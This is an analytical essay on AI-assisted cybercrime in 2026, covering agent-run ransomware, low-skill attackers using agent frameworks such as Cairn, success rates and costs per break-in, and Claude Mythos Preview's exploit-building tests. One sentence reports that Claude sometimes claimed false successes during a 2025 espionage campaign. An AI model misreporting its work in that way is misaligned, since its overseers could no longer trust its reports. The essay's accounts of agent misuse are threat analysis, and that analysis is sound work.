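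### Who disputes the account

No one seems to have shown that any of Sysdig's main findings is false. But Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) points out that the account rests on a single vendor's report, and Sysdig has not named the victim, who could have confirmed it. At least one online commenter thought the affair felt fake. The published timestamps and server addresses make fabrication less likely, since other companies could look for the same traces.

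Much of the exaggeration came later. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reported "no human at the keyboard", and according to the page's description, no human had directed the agent. On the same day, CyberScoop quoted Clark saying that a person had "set up and pointed the operation". According to a TechCrunch article excerpted in HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, this did not contradict Sysdig's original claim. That is true if "end-to-end" excludes picking the victim and renting the servers, but few readers would understand it that way.

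News reports got other details wrong too. Because the agent had gathered access keys for four AI companies, CyberScoop reported that several AI models had taken part. According to Сизов (2026), in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*, Clark later explained that the keys were just part of what the agent stole. Axios reported in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that the agents had negotiated with the victim, which does not appear in Sysdig's report.

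The most useful criticism came from Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes his complaint that second-hand reports had overlooked the operator. Walton thought the lost key and the doubtful payment address were typical of an amateur.

He meant this partly as reassurance, but it also supports Sysdig's larger point. If the operator was an amateur, an amateur with an AI agent destroyed a production database, which is the kind of uplift that matters for unskilled attackers. The lost key doesn't help the victim either. Most of the harm in Murray and colleagues' ransomware estimate came from recovery costs, so an attacker who mishandles the payment can still do most of the damage.

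Walton's inference is uncertain, though, because a competent criminal can be careless with a new tool. This attacker had servers ready and may have had an administrator's password. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially run the same kind of operation. She may be right, but a single attack by someone of unknown skill isn't enough to show it.

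### The argument for dismissing JadePuffer

After three disappointing episodes, a reader might reason as follows.

1. Earlier claims that AI was running ransomware were inflated.
2. The JadePuffer claim comes from the same kind of source.
3. So the JadePuffer claim is inflated too.

The first premise is largely true, though ESET's and Google's own wording was more careful than the headlines. The second is true of the motive, since Sysdig, like Safe Security and ESET, sells protection against attacks. It is much less true of the evidence, because Clark published code, times and addresses, whereas Siegel and colleagues gave no method for identifying AI use.

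Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a record of false alarms only sets the starting odds. To use invented numbers, suppose three in four such claims are inflated, so a new one starts with a 25% chance of being sound. If evidence as detailed as Sysdig's is five times as likely to accompany a sound claim as an inflated one, the odds rise from 1:3 to 5:3, or a chance of about 63%, and keeping the estimate at 25% would mean ignoring the evidence.

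The models had also changed between the claims. If the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete doubled every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, it would have more than quadrupled in the ten months between PromptLock and JadePuffer. RAND's two studies also suggest that the models became more capable. The claim that AI cannot run a ransomware attack may therefore have been accurate in August 2025 but not by the following summer.

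### Who gains from the claims

All four episodes involved commercial interests. Beaumont said that Safe Security was using the MIT paper to sell an AI product, and that the paper did not disclose that MIT academics sat on the company's advisory board. Clark's recommendations to defenders include runtime threat detection, which Sysdig sells. Google sells AI models and security services.

AI developers have mixed incentives. A report that criminals have used a company's model advertises how capable the model is and how closely the company watches its users. But it also shows that the safeguards failed, which may bring complaints from customers and questions from regulators. A developer may therefore gain from exaggerating one case and keeping quiet about another. Sceptics can have interests too. Expel is also a security company, and advice that the old fundamentals still matter is convenient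 for it because its services are built on them. University researchers also gain attention from a frightening prototype.

A company's financial interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false, because companies that profit from alarm sometimes report real threats. People with a financial interest also hold most of the evidence about ransomware, since victims tend to keep quiet and those who see the attacker's code are usually paid to look for it. A reader who rejected every claim from a company selling security would lose almost all of the evidence, including the incident data that Beaumont used against the MIT paper.

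Sysdig's interest in the story would distort some parts of its claim more than others. Words such as "first" and "end-to-end" bring publicity and are hard to disprove. Clark's statement that the skill needed for ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent" calls for the same caution, since he did not test anybody's skill. The timestamps are more credible, because inventing them would risk Sysdig's reputation. Clark also deserves some credit for volunteering facts that made his story less dramatic, including the old vulnerabilities, the unverified theft and the password of unknown origin.

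### The argument that a wave will follow

The alarmed version starts from the same attack.

1. An AI agent has carried out most of a real ransomware attack.
2. Running such an agent is cheap and takes little skill.
3. Criminals adopt whatever is cheap and easy.
4. So a wave of similar attacks will follow.

The first premise is probably true, and the second is partly established. RAND's agent was cheap to run, and Clark notes that an attacker using stolen access to an AI model might pay almost nothing, but how much skill JadePuffer needed is unknown.

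The third premise is the weakest. Criminals compare a new tool with the one they already have, and an affiliate whose rented ransomware brings in payments has little reason to switch to an agent that loses the key. In the four-factor model of harm, a demonstration shows that the chance of success is above zero, but not how many attackers will try or how often.

Early evidence on adoption was mixed. Clark told CyberScoop in July that Sysdig had not seen operations against other victims. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the operator returned to the same server that month with ransomware built to destroy AI model files. That suggests persistence and better tools, but not wider use. The security firm ZeroFox had seen a boom in malicious chatbots and stolen AI accounts in the first half of 2026, but no packaged kits for agent-run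 attacks on sale. It considered the agents' output unreliable and expected the next such campaign to come from an unknown or little-regarded group.

Axios, however, found researchers who thought the barriers were falling. Freely downloadable models were catching up with the closed ones, underground markets were selling models with their safeguards removed, and hackers were getting used to adding AI to their routines. Walton told Axios that most hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT, because running an open model takes expertise and computing power.

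Total ransomware figures don't show how many attackers used AI. The security company NCC Group counted 894 victim listings in July 2026, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026). That was about 160 more than in June, a 22% rise, and the highest monthly total of the year so far. Reporting the rise alongside JadePuffer makes it look like the start of a wave of AI attacks.

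A case from that autumn shows how hard such a count would be. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) described an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang who had broken into a group of British schools with familiar tools. Between tasks the attacker paused for minutes, like a person deciding what to do next. After an error, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether it changed one detail or everything, which looked more like a language model. Baciu's team at the security company Bitdefender inferred that a person and an AI had shared the work. But they could not examine the attacker's computer, so they could not tell whether an agent had run the commands or a person had pasted them from a chatbot.

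## Low-skill criminals with AI agents

Bitdefender could not examine the 3AM attacker's computer, but in several other cases from 2026, researchers read working files that attackers had left exposed on the internet. The files show what the attackers asked AI systems for, how many targets they tried and where they got stuck. Like court records, this evidence is skewed towards careless attackers, but it is the most direct evidence available of how ordinary criminals work with AI.

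### The FortiGate break-ins

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Companies place these firewalls between their own networks and the internet. Amazon's threat researchers found the attacker's publicly accessible server, which held attack plans written by AI, the settings of victims' firewalls and the source code of the attacker's tools.

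The firewalls' owners had left the administrators' login page open to the internet, with a weak or commonly reused password and no second login check. As far as Amazon could tell, the attacker did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

Amazon rated the operator's own ability as low to medium. The operator could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but could not repair an exploit that failed or improvise when a network differed from the AI's plan. At least two commercial AI services supplied the plans and wrote the scripts. Amazon would normally expect scripts in this number and variety to come from a well-resourced team of developers.

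Behind the firewalls, the attacker copied complete password databases from several organisations and went after their backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before they encrypt anything. Amazon doesn't report that any ransomware followed. The attacker mostly failed against better-defended systems and usually moved on to easier targets. In notes on these failures, the attacker recorded patched software, closed ports and flaws that did not apply to the victim's version, and described one victim's key systems as "well-protected".

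Amazon also calls the attacker "unsophisticated", which slightly understates the skill of someone it rates as low to medium. A person who can take over the system that manages all of a company's accounts knows more than the boy who scanned TalkTalk's website. The attacker also worked for more than five weeks, which fits the second level of RAND's scale better than the first.

An attacker without AI could also have broken into many firewalls like these. Mirai had spread in much the same way, through factory passwords. Cybersecurity Dive noted that FortiGate firewalls had already been frequent targets in recent months. The figure of 600 overstates the number of victims, because Amazon saw clusters of devices that seemed to belong to a single organisation.

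The attacker's work after the break-ins is better evidence of uplift. Mirai's operators wanted only the devices, whereas this attacker had to make sense of hundreds of firewall settings, enter unfamiliar networks and find the valuable accounts. An unskilled attacker with the same free tools but no AI would probably have got stuck at that stage. Amazon believes the campaign would once have taken a much larger and more skilled team, and the AI probably did save a lot of labour. But Amazon says only that the attacker got deep into "multiple" organisations, and three would be much less impressive than sixty. It also doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried and failed to enter.

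Future attackers may not fail where this one did. According to Amazon, the AI mostly wrote plans and tools that a person then used, and the person was often the weak point. RAND's repeat of its trial suggests that an agent that reads its own error messages would get past some of those obstacles, but it would still face patched software and closed ports.

### What Cisco Talos found in attackers' logs

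AI programming tools such as Claude Code and Cursor keep records of their users' instructions. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers accidentally exposed some of these records online, and Cisco's threat research group collected them. The group's analysis, *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Cisco Talos, 2026), concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI helps. Novices got working tools that did little and that they could not improve, while skilled attackers got far more from AI.

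One of the novices wanted a program for denial-of-service attacks and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions already. The novice knew little about programming and left all the development to the model. The basic program worked, but it seemed to need endless repairs and changes. Anyone could have downloaded Mirai's source code ten years earlier and run a botnet with it, so the AI gave the novice little that ready-made tools didn't already offer.

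At the other extreme, the operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus split each attack among more than a dozen specialised agents. The toolkit could go from researching a victim to securing lasting access without human input. Over several months, its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, while no novice in the collection managed anything similar.

The operator with the clearest numbers falls between these two. This person, probably a French speaker, targeted websites with a publicly known flaw in a popular web framework. They used AI to help turn published research and exploit code into software that looked for vulnerable sites and collected passwords and access keys from them. The target list had 9,180 hosts (separate sites or machines), and the stolen files came from 54 of them, a success rate of 0.6%.

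It is hard to say whether that is good or bad. The 9,180 hosts were probably the remainder of a much longer list, since the operator mentioned 90 million web addresses in the instructions to the AI. Against that list, the rate is about one in 1.7 million. The number of victims may also be too low, because the operator mentioned a large earlier haul of data in the same instructions.

Cisco Talos rates this operator as intermediate at running attacks and somewhat weaker at programming, so the operator is not a beginner. The case resembles the 2016 Uber breach, in which Mereacre and Glover reportedly paid a programmer for a script to check their long list of logins. In this case, ten years later, AI did the programmer's work. Its help was worth at least the programmer's fee, and probably more, because it was also available for every later change.

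Another operator in the collection, also rated intermediate, got into 814 computers running a file-sharing program, mostly because the owners had kept its default password. The operator used them to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 mining at once. The operator used AI for other work on the same servers, but Cisco Talos found no direct evidence that it had helped build or run the mining operation. If AI played no part, a moderately skilled person used weak passwords to get into more machines than the FortiGate attacker did. Company firewalls are more valuable than home computers, but the comparison is another reason not to treat the FortiGate attacker's 600 devices as a sign of what AI can do.

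The researchers picked their cases to cover a range of uses and abilities, so nobody can calculate from them how much the average novice gains from AI. Some of the people in these cases may also have been honest security testers, because testers often ask an AI for the same things criminals do.

### The price of a break-in with Cairn

The espionage group GTG-1002 had to build its own software for running AI agents, but by the autumn of 2026 an attacker could download something similar. Cairn is an open-source program that people use for penetration testing, among other things. The user gives it a starting point and a goal. AI agents then record what they find, choose a next action and repeat this until they reach the goal or have nothing left to try, unless the user stops them first. A web control panel displays their progress.

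*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports that the security company NorForge searched for panels that anyone could open and found more than 20 that were probably controlled by criminals. The largest group worked in Chinese and had 14 panels with more than 1,100 attack projects. It mostly attacked organisations in the US, Japan and Australia, and seemed to want lasting access to online shops and payment systems so that it could profit later.

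Journalists supplied the rest of the figures. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports that a single operator had attacked more than 1,200 sites since 25 September and breached sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Fadda (2026), in *Dentro Cairn*, puts the budget at $5,000. With these three numbers, the cost of a break-in is simple to work out:

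cost per break-in = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Each attempt cost about $4.17 ($5,000 ÷ 1,200), and about 8.3% of attempts succeeded (100 ÷ 1,200). That works out to $50 per successful break-in, which matches the "roughly fifty dollars a break-in" in slabb's *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login* (2026). Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a slightly higher cost of around $5 per project, which would bring the cost per break-in to $60.

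The figures agree, but they don't confirm one another, because they all seem to come from the same investigation. Somebody may also have calculated the price per break-in from the other numbers.

Cost per success is the right measure when an attacker can try many targets, as Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* argues. In Irregular's laboratory tests, agents solved web security challenges mostly for less than $10 each, but every challenge contained a flaw to find. In the Cairn campaign, about eleven in twelve attempts failed, so the cost per success has to include the cost of those failures.

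Almost anyone can afford $50. At these rates, the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest level of attacker would pay for 240 attempts and 20 break-ins. The campaign was also fast. It had been running for 24 days when Reuters reported on it, so it got through about 50 sites a day. A person who spent only an hour on each site would have needed 30 weeks of full-time work.

The price probably leaves out the operator's time and the setup work. It is also unclear what the money bought, because Reuters could not determine whether the operator had stolen any data. One project that Snorre describes ended with the agents planting a backdoor on a major US retailer's website. That could be worth thousands of dollars to a criminal who uses it to steal card numbers, but it is worth nothing if it is never used. The count of 100 companies may also be too high if it relies on what the agents recorded, since Claude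 sometimes reported false successes in the 2025 espionage campaign.

A bigger gap is that nobody ran an ordinary scanner with published exploits against the same 1,200 sites. If a scanner would have got into 60 of the 100 sites the agents broke into, the agents added 40 break-ins, at $125 each. If it would have got into only 10, they added 90, at about $56 each. Either price is low, but in the first case a scanner could have made most of the break-ins without the agents.

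### Whether an open panel means an unskilled operator

People naturally assume that hackers who forget to secure their own control panel are amateurs. Snorre found no obvious state activity on the open panels and similarly assumed that state hackers would know how to secure them.

But Cairn comes without a login, as slabb found by reading its code, so a panel is open unless its owner restricts access. Snorre also found many open panels that apparently belonged to legitimate security testers, who were exposing their clients' weaknesses. If professionals make this mistake too, an open panel is weak evidence that its owner is a beginner.

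The largest group had also automated its choice of targets, using a system that found suitable shops, tested them and handed them to the agents. A typical task in its queue described the sites as real shops in four countries with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and said that software had checked that they accepted orders. The system looks like the work of a competent programmer who had planned the operation as a business.

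It could also be the work of a beginner who asked an AI to build it. Fadda reports that each attack needed an instruction of fewer than 100 characters, which is enough for a few sentences in Chinese, and the group's software seems to have written many of these instructions itself. The skill of the people behind this campaign is therefore unknown. They also may not be typical of Cairn's users, since Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three groups were misusing the program.

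Some of Cairn's users were probably spies. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that Chinese-speaking attackers used it in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. They gained access or took data at 10 of those organisations (Zorz, 2026, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*). The targets included chip suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups, and Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the purpose was to collect intelligence for China. A screenshot in the article shows the group's copy of Cairn behind a login page, so Snorre's assumption about spies holds in this case.

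This case is still informative about beginners, even though the group was not low-skill, because the operators did so little. They often typed only a web address and a one-line goal. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran all 25 operations, which lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. At a US teachers' union, the agents logged access to more than a million member records.

The operators had some advantages that a beginner would lack. They used a modified version of Cairn with an extra set of attack skills, and for one target somebody had gathered shared passwords beforehand. Most of the weaknesses were familiar, including default passwords, old published flaws and faulty login checks. Unit 42 concluded that AI had allowed the operators to attack more targets more thoroughly, but had not made the attacks more complex. An experienced human tester would probably have found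 many of the same weaknesses, but would have struggled to work on 19 organisations within two weeks.

### "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers"

Anthropic went further in September 2026. The sentence above is a heading in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

The case that supports it best is that of a lone French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons. In spring 2026, this person used Claude to attack European political parties, news media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped the hacktivist develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist combined the stolen data, which included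 records of party donors and members, with tens of millions of rows from other leaks, and published a service for searching by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

A hacktivist with ready-made tools could have broken into some neglected political websites at any time in the past twenty years. Finding a new flaw in WordPress is well above that baseline, and so is building the search service, which would have been a large project for one programmer. This is the strongest sign of uplift in any of the field cases if the hacktivist was a beginner, but Anthropic doesn't describe what this person could do without Claude.

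Most of the other attackers in the hacking cases were clearly skilled. One was a suspected Russian state espionage operator. Another group included two students of computer and communication engineering, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Others were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established extortion collective. Anthropic itself describes the opportunistic criminals in this part of its report as "advanced threat actors". These cases show skilled people doing more with AI, which is a different claim from the one in the heading. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical.

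Anthropic's heading uses the word "sophisticated", but "Large attacks no longer require large teams" would have been more accurate. Anthropic concedes that the attacks used familiar methods, including stolen passwords, unpatched devices, phishing and the kind of database flaw that exposed TalkTalk. They took less labour, however, because individual operators could handle dozens of victims and sometimes complete a breach in two or three hours.

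The company sensibly defines uplift as the extra harm that AI makes possible, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. In the four-factor model, speed and scale mostly raise the number of attempts, while depth raises the harm from each success. But the company doesn't estimate what the attackers it describes would have done without AI. It says that a year earlier their campaigns would have needed many skilled operators, which is the same kind of judgement as its ten-person estimate for GTG-1002. It also separates autonomy from harm, noting that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

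### Counting techniques

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's researchers matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the American research organisation MITRE. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

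The gap is surprisingly small, and Anthropic concludes that the number of techniques an attacker uses is no longer a good guide to how dangerous they are. The longer analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), gives each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with this score. Technical skill, which is part of the score, had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of it. Squaring these correlations shows that the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the risk score, and skill for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

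The data do not show that AI has made novices almost as capable as experts, because the researchers counted the techniques for which people used the model, whether or not the attack worked. A novice who gets code for 16 techniques and fails at all of them has the same count as an expert who succeeds with 16. Guru and colleagues state that their risk scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

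Guru and colleagues also suggest that using 16 techniques might have been the mark of a well-resourced group five years earlier, but they have no figures from that time to compare with. Rented malware and free hacking tools combine many techniques in one package, so a script kiddie might have used quite a few even then. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which could have left out novices who asked for one or two things and gave up. The remaining novices would then look more like experts.

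This helps explain why Anthropic's findings appear to conflict with those of Cisco Talos, whose researchers found that skill mattered a great deal. The Talos researchers looked at how well the attackers' tools worked, while Anthropic's researchers counted what the attackers tried to do. AI seems to have expanded what novices can attempt much more than it has improved their results.

Guru and colleagues found two better signs of a dangerous attacker. One is using AI inside a network the attacker has already entered. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move from one machine to another, and their average risk score was about ten points above the mean. The other is the software around the model, which lets it carry out many steps in a row. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts, but it received the maximum score because of its software. Cairn's release makes the second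 sign less useful because attackers can now get such software without being able to write it.

### Success rates and how attackers chose their targets

Few accounts of cybercrime include the number of failures, so it is worth putting the available figures side by side.

| Case | Operator's skill | Tried | Got into | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls (AWS) | Low to medium | Unknown | Over 600 devices | Unknown |
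| Web framework flaw (Cisco Talos) | Intermediate | 9,180 hosts | 54 | 0.6% |
| Second file-sharing program, no direct link to AI (Cisco Talos) | Intermediate | Over 8,800 | 68 | 0.8% |
| Online shops, with Cairn (EconoTimes) | Unknown | Over 1,200 sites | Over 100 companies | About 8% |
| Political organisations (Anthropic) | Not rated | 42 | At least 14 | At least 33% |
| Espionage, with Cairn (Zorz) | Probably state-linked | At least 19 | 10 | At most 53% |

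The third row comes from the cryptocurrency miner, who also tried default and weak passwords on a second file-sharing program. The miner's success rate there was about the same as that of the operator whose tools AI helped to write. This is a reason not to treat a success rate as a measure of uplift, though it doesn't prove that the AI was useless, because the two were attacking different weaknesses.

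Success rates rise as target lists get shorter. An attacker with thousands of targets spends a few seconds of a program's time on each, while one with 19 can let an agent spend two days on a single organisation. The rates also depend on what counts as success. The espionage figure counts any access or data obtained, so it presumably includes an open registration page that exposed about 500 user records. None of this depends on AI, since human attackers also succeed more often when they concentrate on a few well-chosen targets.

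The online shops are the most unusual row. Attackers used to have to choose between checking thousands of targets superficially and attacking a few carefully, because careful attacks took a person's time. The Cairn campaign attacked more than a thousand sites individually, for about $4.17 each. That increases the risk to businesses that have been safe mainly because no criminal had got round to them. At that price, Mereacre and Glover could have examined a thousand of their unused logins more closely for about $4,200.

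None of the operators in the table is clearly a beginner. The hacker who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex comes closer, but most of the field evidence is about people with some experience who used AI for skills they lacked, often programming. They are easier to find than true beginners because they succeed often enough for somebody to investigate. The cases are therefore better evidence about moderately skilled criminals than about script kiddies.

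### What mistakes cost the attacker

The security company Proofpoint argued in November 2026 that relying on AI causes attackers to make mistakes and adds little sophistication to their attacks.

Plenty of evidence supports the first part. Cisco Talos describes a bulk emailer who left nearly all the programming to AI. The messages failed a standard authentication check on every day in the records, and Gmail began to limit them. The AI spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced. Another operator, who may have been a legitimate tester at least some of the time, had an AI try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Free tools could have produced the same results years ago.

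Amazon's and Unit 42's findings support the second part. The main exception is the hacktivist's WordPress exploit, which was more advanced than anything in the other low-skill cases.

But an attacker doesn't need sophistication to do a lot of damage, and failed attempts are cheap. If the AI's mistakes had halved the success rate of the Cairn campaign, each break-in would have cost $100 instead of $50. Anterola and colleagues assume that a low-skill break-in costs the victim $20,000. An attacker who pocketed even 1% of that would still have received $200, twice the $100 spent.

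A failed attempt costs the attacker a few dollars, but a mistake that exposes them does more harm. An unlocked server can reveal the victims, the tools and the stolen passwords all at once. Amazon shared what it found on the FortiGate attacker's server so that others could disrupt the campaign, and NorForge was trying to have the open Cairn panels taken down.

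## Claude Mythos Preview and the finding of new flaws

The attackers in these cases mostly got in through weak passwords or flaws that others had already published. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but would not release it to the public, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting new flaws.

Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. Many of the flaws were 10 or 20 years old. The table lists four of the flaws it found.

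| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash the machine from a distance |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take full control without logging in |
| FFmpeg, which many services use to process video | 16 years | Crash the program, probably little more |
| Unnamed software that runs virtual machines | Not stated | Crash the host machine, conceivably more |

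Only the FreeBSD flaw in this list would have given an attacker control of the machine. The model also combined several Linux flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

The researchers gave copies of the model a program's source code and a one-paragraph request, and had each copy focus on a different file. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total, uncovering the 27-year-old flaw and producing several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

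The largest measured gain was in building exploits. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test. Two successes are too few to give a precise ratio, but the gap is too wide to be luck. Even if Opus 4.6 had succeeded seven times, Mythos Preview would still have succeeded about 26 times as often.

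Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of documents describing some of the findings it withheld. These will let it prove later that it had the documents in April, but not that the flaws are serious. The best evidence on severity came from contractors hired by Anthropic, who gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports.

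Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It expected other developers to reach the same ability before long, and wanted defenders to fix the most important software first. In October 2026 it moved to three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

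### What experts and beginners could do with it

Unskilled attackers do not find zero-days, so comparing Mythos Preview with them would give an enormous but meaningless ratio. The right comparison for finding flaws is with an expert who has the same code, time and money, but nobody has published such a test. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Mozilla's opinion is informed, but it was also a partner with free access.

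The baseline from the earlier cases becomes relevant once beginners get either the model or its results. Carlini and colleagues offer some evidence about access to the model. They report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. But the engineers were professional programmers at the company that built the model, and Anthropic doesn't say how often such attempts failed.

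Newly found flaws can reach beginners through patches, because a patch reveals where the flaw was. Turning a patch into an exploit used to be slow, specialised work. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

Researchers tested how much faster a model could turn security patches into working exploits. From 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built eight exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The public model Opus 4.8 built two. From 21 Windows patches, for which no source code was available, Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account. No other model built any. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

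Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" can turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. But the model exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each set, and the Windows exploits cost about $15,000. Security researchers also built the test, switched off the safeguards and ran the Firefox engine outside the full browser.

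At that price, the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest level of attacker would cover half the cost of a Windows exploit. But once somebody has built an exploit, script kiddies can run copies of it, as they did with Mirai.

### Epoch AI's review

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

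A model seven months ahead of trend in April 2026 has an ability that would otherwise have arrived around November, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the whole interval. The lead is real, but its length limits how much time Anthropic could give defenders by restricting the model, since other developers were moving along the same trend.

On a test that required exploits for 41 flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview got complete control on 16 to 18 and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester. The UK AI Security Institute also found an improvement on its simulated networks. Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good and that its public release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which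 was close to GPT-5.5, and several other tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities published in May at 21 well-known organisations was 3.6 times the 2025 baseline, a rise of 262%. But Project Glasswing brought a surge of spending. The companies would have got the same rise by running 3.6 times as many searches with an older model, if each search had been as productive as before.

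Older models could also find flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox in two weeks, a month before the Mythos announcement. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox, 271 of them attributable to Mythos Preview. That is a striking increase, but without knowing how many searches were run, we can't tell how much of it came from a better model and how much from a bigger effort.

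The main counterexample was curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview produced five reports on it, of which one identified a minor flaw and four were wrong. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, and it is a much smaller target than a browser, so there may have been little left to find. The result is therefore better evidence of the earlier tools' quality than of a weakness in Mythos Preview.

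Epoch AI's best guess was that the model was better at finding flaws because it raised fewer false alarms and was a better judge of which flaws mattered. Epoch AI cites curl's maintainers as support for the claim about false alarms, which is odd because four of the five reports were wrong.

### Showing a model the flawed code

Two days after the announcement, many people were already sharing a claim that small models could find the same flaws. The claim came from Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an article for AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Fort gave small, cheap models the functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) that contained the published flaws. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, even though the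 request pointed to the relevant behaviour.

Fort says the test did not involve searching a whole program. Readers discussing *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to finding a needle among a couple of straws instead of in a haystack. The test also did not measure false alarms until a critic asked how the models handled the repaired code. Fort then showed six models the corrected FreeBSD function three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs.

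Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would raise ten true alarms and 6,660 false ones, so a person would have to check 667 reports for each real flaw. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code should be lower than two-thirds, because ordinary code looks much less like flawed code than a repaired function does. But even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms alongside the ten true ones.

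Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports a harder test, in which the code-scanning software company gave five leading models the whole file and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. According to the penetration tester's essay, none found the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw, and most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed to the right function.

However, Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that two of the same models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, found the FreeBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw, and the two models made only partial progress on flaws in FFmpeg and another program. Scanning a file cost less than $30. If both companies reported their tests accurately, the instructions and software around a model can determine whether it finds a flaw. Fort argues the same and seems to be right on this point.

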